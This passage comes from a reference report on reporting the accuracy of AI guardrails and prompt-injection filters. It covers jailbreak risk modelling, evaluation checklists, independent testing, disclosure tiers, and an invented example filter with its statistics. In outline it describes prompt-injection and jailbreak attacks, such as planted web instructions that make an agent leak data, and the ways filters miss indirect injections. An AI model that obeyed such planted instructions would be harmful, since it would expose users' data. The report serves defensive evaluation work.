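If the developer has set a limit of $5 million, the safeguards in the last row are good enough, but those in the row above are not. The formula gives odd results for very strong safeguards because it assumes that attackers keep struggling with the assistant even when they would do better to ignore it. If the safeguards added more than nine days to each day's work, the formula would give a lower expected damage with the assistant than without it. A developer should treat a negative uplift as zero.

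The limit, which Clymer and colleagues call T, also determines when the developer has to act. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, and keeps the red team working after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass T, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt.

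They call the month arbitrary and leave faster harms as an open problem. In a prompt injection attack, an instruction planted in a web page could make an agent leak data within minutes, so a vendor that protects agents can't assume it will have a month before harm occurs.

Clymer and colleagues describe their formula as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, but the researchers argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Much of the evidence in the safety case is "expert assessment", and a developer could get a reassuring number by choosing optimistic experts.

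The measurements of effort are useful even without the formula. A vendor could publish the curve of time against successful attacks, which is harder to misread than a percentage of blocked attacks. According to the safety case, for such a curve to be believable, the testers should be more skilled than the expected attackers, have at least the same resources and information, earn large rewards for success, and own no shares in the company.

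### STREAM's criteria and scoring

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for a different kind of test, which measures whether a model knows enough to help someone misuse chemistry or biology. AI companies publish the results in model reports, also called system cards. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

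| Group | Criteria | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in question, the results that would confirm or rule out a concern, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, quality control, and details of the human or automated graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safety measures switched on, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
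| Performance | 3 | Summary statistics, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, forecasts, time for review before release, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so usually at most 23 apply to a single test. Each criterion lists minimum elements and additional elements for full credit. A report partially satisfies a criterion if it includes all the minimum elements, and satisfies it if it also includes all or most of the additional ones. If a company leaves out a detail for security reasons, it can still get credit by showing the detail to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement.

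Like STARD, STREAM assesses the reporting and not the test itself.

### Three model reports scored against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write STREAM. Two of them usually scored each test independently, then the group settled disagreements and sent the scores to the companies for comment.

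| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, about laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | The best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion at least partially, and for eight of those, at least one report met it in full. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, did not fully explain how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and did not specify what results would have overturned their conclusions.

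Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of virology troubleshooting in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The report named the single-answer format but included no warning that it might hide an improvement.

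The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is loose because the experts took the harder version of the test.

The companies released these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores do not measure how well anyone followed it. Reed and colleagues also chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time. Other companies' reports were probably worse, and reports may have improved since. In a count of criteria, giving an example question counts as much as stating what result would overturn the conclusion, though the latter is arguably far more important.

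### Which criteria suit safety tools

Many of the criteria work for a guardrail or scanner with small changes:

| STREAM criterion | Equivalent for a safety tool |
|---|---|
| Results that would confirm or rule out a concern | Error rates, set before the test, at which the vendor would rework the tool |
| Example question and answer | A sample harmless item and a redacted attack, with their labels |
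| Comparison of an automated grader with people | The same check on any model that labels the test cases |
| Safety measures switched on | The other protective layers that were active in the test |
| Results under other conditions | Results without the tool and at other thresholds |
| Human baseline | The error rates of whatever the tool would replace, such as a person approving each action |

A company that makes little effort to elicit good answers in a test of dangerous knowledge will get too low a score and underestimate the danger. A guardrail vendor can get a misleadingly high score by using weak attacks. The equivalent of good elicitation in a guardrail test is therefore a strong attacker, and the vendor should describe the attackers' skill, time and rewards, as Clymer and colleagues do.

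STREAM's request for forecasts doesn't transfer well to guardrails. A company can extrapolate from one model to the next, but a guardrail's future sensitivity depends on what attackers invent. A date for the next test would be more useful to a buyer than a forecast.

STREAM also has gaps that matter for safety tools. Its criteria do not cover false alarms, operating points or base rates, because a test of knowledge has no harmless cases that could be wrongly flagged. Its first version excludes red teaming, so it has no rules for reporting adaptive attacks. STARD and STARD-AI cover most of the missing statistics, but a vendor would have to take the threat model from elsewhere.

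### Independence and access

A complete report can still mislead if the testers depended on the vendor or saw too little of the product. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that addresses both problems. Transluce's invitation to the network's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from organisations including METR, RAND and SecureBio.

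SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to write AEF-1 and has published how it follows the standard:

| AEF-1 topic | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Tests a version close to the released one, requests another without safety filters, and reports any access that was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses all funding and refuses payment that depends on the results |
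| Autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports |
| Transparency | Reports the tests, settings, model versions, results and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and states whether the omissions affect the conclusions |

SecureBio lets developers see its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but it does not let them remove unfavourable results. This report counts SecureBio as independent even though it accepts money from some companies to cover its costs.

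It also goes beyond AEF-1 in three ways that would suit tests of guardrails. It keeps some test questions entirely private and compares scores on these with scores on the others, which can expose a model that has trained on the test. It gives developers only overall scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular questions. It publishes its own report alongside the company's when the results are suitable for publication. By comparison, Anthropic's August announcement gives readers only the customer's summary of the commissioned test of Auto Mode.

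The counterpart to the version without filters is a run of the same attacks with the guardrail off, as in the Auto Mode test.

Government institutes have begun to agree on similar rules. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

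The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may not be better. (When both models answer the same questions, counting the questions on which they differ is a more sensitive test than looking for overlapping intervals.)

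The guidance also recommends explaining whether a result concerns one attempt or a user who rephrases the same request hundreds of times.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Vendors have reason to object to all these templates, because a list of the attacks that got past a guardrail shows people how to defeat it. The Canadian institute agrees that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Publication can also ruin the test, because developers may train later models on the questions.

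The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is one answer. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and its proposal sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, participants, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
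| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\*, outline of any enhancements to the model\* |
| 3 | Those responsible for fixing or containing the problem | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private test data |

An asterisk means the tier may change depending on the results. For example, evaluators would normally name the model they tested, but not if naming it would point attackers to a model with an exploitable weakness.

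A hospital or bank that wanted to buy a guardrail would usually be outside the trusted networks. If a vendor applied the tiers to its guardrail, the buyer could check some parts of a validity claim and not others:

| Buyer's question | Tier | Can the buyer check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How did the tool do on a public benchmark? | 1 | Yes, by running the benchmark again |
| How did it do on the vendor's private test? | 1 for the summary, 3 for the data | No, the buyer has to trust the summary |
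| Do the private test cases resemble the buyer's traffic? | 3 | Only roughly, from the outline and examples |
| Did the vendor train the tool on the test cases? | 3 | No |
| What exactly could the attackers know and do? | 2 | No |
| Which attacks got through? | 3 | No |

Buyers can check only the results on public benchmarks, which are the benchmarks most likely to be in a detector's training data. They can partly compensate by measuring the false positive rate on their own traffic, but few could build a good set of attacks.

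The asterisks also bias the published results. Holding back a bad result until someone has fixed the weakness is sensible for security, but it means that good results appear sooner and more often than bad ones. Readers who see only the published results will overestimate how well tools work. A vendor could reduce this bias by announcing each test before it starts and later publishing either the result or a date for releasing it. The Forum suggests that evaluators might share details of a vulnerability more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months.

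The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a company uses a test to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The same reasoning applies to a vendor that advertises "0 percent attack success", because that claim also rests on the absence of failures.

Most of the details missing from the cases in earlier sections would hardly help an attacker. Pieces could have defined a "severe" hallucination, and *Gate AI* could have published its stricter threshold. The number of scenarios, the number of tries, the attackers' freedom to adapt and a five-line summary of who attacked a guardrail are also safe to publish. By contrast, the Forum keeps "fully specified" threat models out of the public tier because a detailed route to a biological weapon is dangerous in itself.

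It is harder to decide whether vendors should publish detection rates for each type of attack. If a vendor admits that its tool misses most indirect injections, attackers learn to use them. But attackers could often learn this by buying the tool and testing it, while an honest buyer who doesn't know about the weakness may rely on the tool to block those injections. It seems justified for a vendor to withhold the rates briefly while it works on a fix, but not permanently.

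A buyer has to rely on someone else's word for details that must stay private. STREAM's third-party statements and SecureBio's notes about omissions are useful for this if the statement names the third party, describes what it saw and discloses who paid it.

### NSS Labs' plan for testing guardrails

Commercial testers could do this checking for buyers. NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, published a white paper on guardrails in March 2026. According to Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, it argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests, and it proposes to test three things:

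- how well a guardrail detects threats in the input
- how well it controls data leaving the system in the output
- how well it restrains agents

The tests would be independent, adversarial and based on realistic use. The framework also covers governance, including how an organisation responds when a guardrail fails or slows under heavy load. This is welcome because most published figures do not show what happens to messages when a guardrail times out.

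These areas define the scope of a test, but they don't make two products' results comparable. Testers would also have to use the same mix of attacks, compare the products at the same false positive rate, and allow attackers the same amount of effort.

F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the white paper, and F5 says it contributed its expertise in network security. All three sell guardrails, so they have an interest in which tests become standard. NSS Labs has an interest in persuading companies that they need testing. These interests don't make the framework wrong, and vendors know a lot about how guardrails fail. But a buyer should find out whether any sponsor helped choose the test cases or pass marks for its own products. Under rules like SecureBio's, NSS Labs would disclose who paid for each test and keep control of the results.

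### Outside auditors under the US accord

In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to hire outside auditors in an accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as announcing that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to form internal safety teams and announce how they will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then,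 the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments covers what an auditor may see, how the company pays for the audit, or whether the public will get a report. These are the main subjects of AEF-1. Until the companies settle these questions, a buyer can't treat the fact that a company hired an auditor as evidence about any particular product.

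The accord also concerns the safety of models, not the accuracy of the tools sold to protect them. One aim of the promised controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is close to the job of Auto Mode's classifier, so an auditor of Anthropic might examine Auto Mode. Other signatories also make safety tools, such as Meta's Prompt Guard and Nvidia's SkillSpector. But the dated commitments do not require an audit of any of these tools' error rates, and smaller vendors of detectors and scanners have not signed the accord.

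## A model validity statement, item by item

Some researchers already apply medicine's reporting rules to AI tools that judge text. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether a prompt could stop language models from answering clinical questions confidently when important information was missing. Another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, decided which answers were unsafe. Afrasyab treated this judge as the index test and used blinded physicians, along with a second language model, as the reference standard.

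To measure the judge's sensitivity, Afrasyab picked 72 answers without using the judge's labels. Three physicians reached a usable verdict on 66 of them, and the majority considered 6 unsafe. The judge flagged all 6, but the published rates imply that it also flagged 27 of the 60 safe answers. Its sensitivity was 100% (95% interval 61% to 100%), but its specificity was 55% (42% to 67%) and its positive predictive value 18%, so reporting sensitivity alone would have overstated its accuracy.

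Afrasyab also reports problems that are easy to leave out. In another set of 90 answers, 21 were cut off or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate share of these were answers that both language models had called unsafe. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of that set, partly because 79 of the 90 explanations were nearly identical. The paper includes a checklist based on STARD-AI and other medical guidelines, with reasons for the items that don't apply. The checklist gives the number of limitations as nine, but the paper lists eight, so readers need to check a completed checklist against the paper.

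Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Algorithmic Penalty for Non-Native Voices in Medical Publishing*, registered a plan to test five commercial detectors of AI-written text. They will use 100 medical papers published before 2021, half of them from institutions in English-speaking countries, and 100 texts written by a language model. The papers' dates make the reference standard strong, because nobody could have written them with a modern chatbot. Each group of 50 papers will produce 1,000 scores, since every detector scores two sections of each paper twice. Agha and Anwar withdrew an earlier calculation that treated these scores as 1,000 independent cases, and now count 50 per group.

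Their completed checklist, *AUDIT-AI*, covers all 40 items of STARD-AI and leaves most of the results for the final paper. It can't describe how the developers built the detectors, because the vendors don't disclose this. STARD-AI has no item for a threat model, although the plan involves one. The language model is instructed to avoid a typical AI style, which probably makes its texts harder to detect.

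*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical evidence, uses two other medical guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART.

### Existing checklists for guardrails

At least two published checklists are meant for guardrails. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş end their audit of CASCADE with a ten-item checklist for multi-stage detectors. Besides outcome counts, thresholds and duplicates, they ask for the score behind each decision and for evidence that each stage received the kind of input it was designed for. They also ask whether earlier inputs affect later decisions, as happened during CASCADE's warm-up period. None of the items requires an extra experiment.

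In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers of defences against indirect prompt injection should state what information the defence needs, where it intervenes, which kinds of attack they tested and which are out of scope. They also suggest that developers should create test cases for kinds of attack that existing benchmarks neglect. They classify attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the planted instruction and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. In the nine benchmarks they examined, 13% of the possible pairs of categories never occurred together.

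An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows why coverage matters. None of 40 attacks from a standard benchmark worked on GPT-4o mini, even without a defence, but 45% of the 40 variants they generated in other categories did. The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the success rate for the first set, but that bound applies only to attacks like the original 40. The tasks and success criteria could also differ between the two sets, so the new categories may not explain the whole increase.

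Neither checklist includes the base rate, the source of funding or the attacker's number of tries, and none of Chang and colleagues' five items covers false alarms. Each checklist comes from one research team rather than a broad consensus process like STARD-AI's. No published checklist appears to exist specifically for scanners of agent skills or model files.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against false documents planted in a chatbot's reference material and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use. They want evaluations to include that rate and a description of how the attack set was built. When they removed one telltale feature from a published set of planted documents, a filter's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

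### Fourteen items

The list below is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard.

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Release number, settings, reference data and any language model the tool consults | Crediting one version with another version's results |
| Job | What the tool decides, where in the system, and what happens to a flagged case | Comparing rates for tools that do different things |
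| Components validated and not validated | Every part of the product, marked "tested" or "not tested" | Assuming that a result for one part covers the whole product |
| Data and dates | Sources, collection dates, and numbers of attacks and harmless cases | Applying a result to traffic unlike the test data |
| Separation from training data | Shared sources, near-duplicates and the date of the last training | Mistaking recognition of familiar examples for detection |
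| Reference standard | Who or what labelled the cases, and whether they saw the tool's output | Scoring the tool against labels that it influenced |
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge, access, number of tries and freedom to adapt | Treating a fixed test as proof against a determined attacker |
| Operating point | The threshold, the way the testers chose it, and both error rates at that threshold | Combining the best figures from two different settings |
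| Results by subgroup | Counts and intervals for each kind of attack and harmless text | Overlooking a weakness because the average is good |
| Indeterminate results | Numbers of timeouts, crashes and referrals, and how they count | Raising a score by dropping difficult cases |
| Expected base rate | The share of attacks in the intended use, and the resulting predictive value | Expecting most flags to be correct when attacks are rare |
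| Funding and independence | Who paid, who ran the test, who controlled publication, and any unpublished tests | Mistaking a vendor's selected result for an independent one |
| Changes that void the result | Updates and new uses that require another test | Relying on an outdated figure |
| Claims not made | Conclusions that readers might draw but the evidence does not support | Assuming protection that nobody has tested |

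The items on reference standards, subgroups, indeterminate results and funding are adapted from STARD (see "How medicine reports the accuracy of diagnostic tests"). The items on the operating point and the changes that void a result come from "One detector, several scores: thresholds, counting rules and updates", and the rules on independence come from "Reporting templates from government and independent evaluators". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general template for AI evaluations, also includes the question about unpublished tests, as well as one about whether the testers used the released version.

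Publishing the training data makes the separation item much easier to check. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared one detector's published training data with a benchmark that others had cited when praising the detector.

### A completed statement

ExampleFilter is an invented prompt-injection filter for a shop's chatbot, which also reads emails and web pages. Every detail below is invented.

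| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | ExampleFilter 2.3.1, default settings. It consults no other language model. |
| Job | Blocks English text that contains a prompt injection before the chatbot reads it. The test did not measure whether the chatbot would have obeyed. |
| Components | Tested: the text classifier, on user messages, emails and web pages. Not tested: the scanner for file attachments. |
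| Data and dates | 500 direct and 200 indirect attacks, collected from July to October 2026. 10,000 harmless requests to the shop's chatbot, from October 2026. 300 harmless discussions of security from public forums. |
| Separation from training data | Training ended in June 2026. No source supplied both training and test cases, and the testers removed near-duplicates. |
| Reference standard | Two people labelled each case without seeing the filter's output. A third settled disagreements. |
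| Threat model | Attackers wanted to get an instruction past the filter. They could write user messages, emails or web pages, knew nothing about the filter and had one try per attack. No adaptive test has been done. |
| Operating point | Threshold 0.80, chosen on separate data before the test. |
| Results by subgroup | See the next table. |
| Indeterminate results | The filter timed out on 4 indirect attacks and let them through. They count as misses. |
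| Expected base rate | About 1 attack per 1,000 requests. The testers found 10 attacks in 10,010 consecutive requests to the chatbot and included them among the 500 direct attacks. |
| Funding and independence | The vendor paid for the test and ran it. Nobody outside the company has repeated it. There are no unpublished tests of this version. |
| Changes that void the result | A new version or threshold, another language, or a new input format. Customers with different traffic need to measure the false positive rate again. |
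| Claims not made | That the filter resists attackers who study it, protects against attachments, or makes every unflagged message safe. |

The results, with 95% Wilson intervals, are:

| Cases | Flagged | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 480 of 500 | 96.0% | 93.9%–97.4% |
| Indirect attacks | 130 of 200 | 65.0% | 58.2%–71.3% |
| Ordinary requests | 20 of 10,000 | 0.20% | 0.13%–0.31% |
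| Harmless security discussions | 45 of 300 | 15.0% | 11.4%–19.5% |

Leaving out the four timeouts would raise sensitivity to indirect attacks from 65.0% to 66.3%. Readers can tell that the difference is small here only because the statement gives the number of timeouts.

### How the mix of attacks changes the result

The filter caught 610 of the 700 attacks, for a pooled sensitivity of 87.1% (84.5% to 89.4%). That interval contains neither the 96% for direct attacks nor the 65% for indirect ones, so the pooled figure is wrong for any customer who faces only one kind. It depends on the testers' decision to include five direct attacks for every two indirect ones. If a share w of the attacks is direct, then

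sensitivity = 0.96w + 0.65(1 − w)

The next table applies this formula to a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Every row has 1,998 false alarms, on the assumption that the filter flags 0.2% of the harmless requests.

| Attacks in real use | Sensitivity | Attacks missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All direct | 96.0% | 40 | 32% |
| Same mix as the test | 87.1% | 129 | 30% |
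| Half direct, half indirect | 80.5% | 195 | 29% |
| All indirect | 65.0% | 350 | 25% |

The predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, changes little from the first row to the last, while the number of missed attacks rises almost ninefold. A customer who watched only the predictive value could therefore overlook a shift towards indirect attacks.

The predictive value is more sensitive to the false positive rate. With the test's mix of attacks, the interval of 0.13% to 0.31% for the false positive rate on ordinary requests corresponds to a predictive value between 22% and 40%. The type of customer matters even more. At a security company, a fifth of the harmless requests might discuss attacks. The filter would then flag about 3.2% of all harmless requests, and fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

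### Three advertisements rewritten

| Advertisement | Problem | Claim the data support |
|---|---|---|
| "98.6% accurate" | The filter classified 10,845 of 11,000 cases correctly, but 10,000 were ordinary requests. A filter that flagged nothing would score 93.6%. | "In our test, ExampleFilter 2.3.1 caught 96% of direct and 65% of indirect prompt injections. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary requests and 15% of harmless security discussions." |
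| "Stops 96% of attacks hidden in emails and web pages" | The 96% is for direct attacks, which users type in themselves. | "ExampleFilter caught 130 of 200 prompt injections hidden in emails and web pages (65%)." |
| "Protects every message and file against evolving threats" | Nobody has tested attachments or attackers who adapt. | "We tested ExampleFilter on a fixed set of attacks in text. We have not tested it on attachments or against attackers who adapt to it." |

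The arithmetic in the first advertisement is correct. The second applies a real figure to the wrong attacks, much as Workado did with its result for academic text. The third has no evidence, so the vendor can only narrow the claim or run the missing tests.

### A short version for a product page

Most buyers won't read fourteen items on a product page. The page can link to the full statement and give a summary:

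> ExampleFilter 2.3.1 checks English text for prompt injections before a chatbot reads it. In our October 2026 test, at the default threshold of 0.80, it caught 480 of 500 direct attacks (96%) and 130 of 200 indirect attacks (65%). It wrongly flagged 20 of 10,000 ordinary requests to a shop's chatbot (0.2%) and 45 of 300 harmless discussions of security (15%). No test cases came from our training sources. We have not tested file attachments or attackers who adapt to the filter. If 1 in 1,000 of your requests is an attack, we expect about 7 in 10 flags to be false alarms.

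A small vendor may not be able to afford an adaptive test or an outside audit, but it can always say that it hasn't done one. Eight items are essential even for the smallest company: the version, the job, the untested components, the data, the separation from training data, the threat model, the operating point and the results by subgroup. Without them, a buyer can't tell what the percentages refer to. The vendor already knows most of these details. If it built the filter on another company's model, it can write "unknown" for the training data it hasn't seen.

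Stating the expected base rate is less urgent, because buyers can estimate the rate in their own traffic and combine it with the published error rates. The vendor can also describe its reference standard in one sentence.

Labelling more harmless requests is a good use of a limited budget. At ten seconds each, one person could read 10,000 in about 28 hours. Much smaller samples are common. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several injection detectors flagged none of 150 harmless queries, which is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2.4%.

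A sample of 1,000 is better but still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If ExampleFilter's vendor had found 2 false alarms in 1,000 ordinary requests, the rate would still be 0.2%, but the interval would run from 0.05% to 0.73%. With one attack per 1,000 requests and the same mix of attacks, the predictive value could be anywhere from 11% to 61%.
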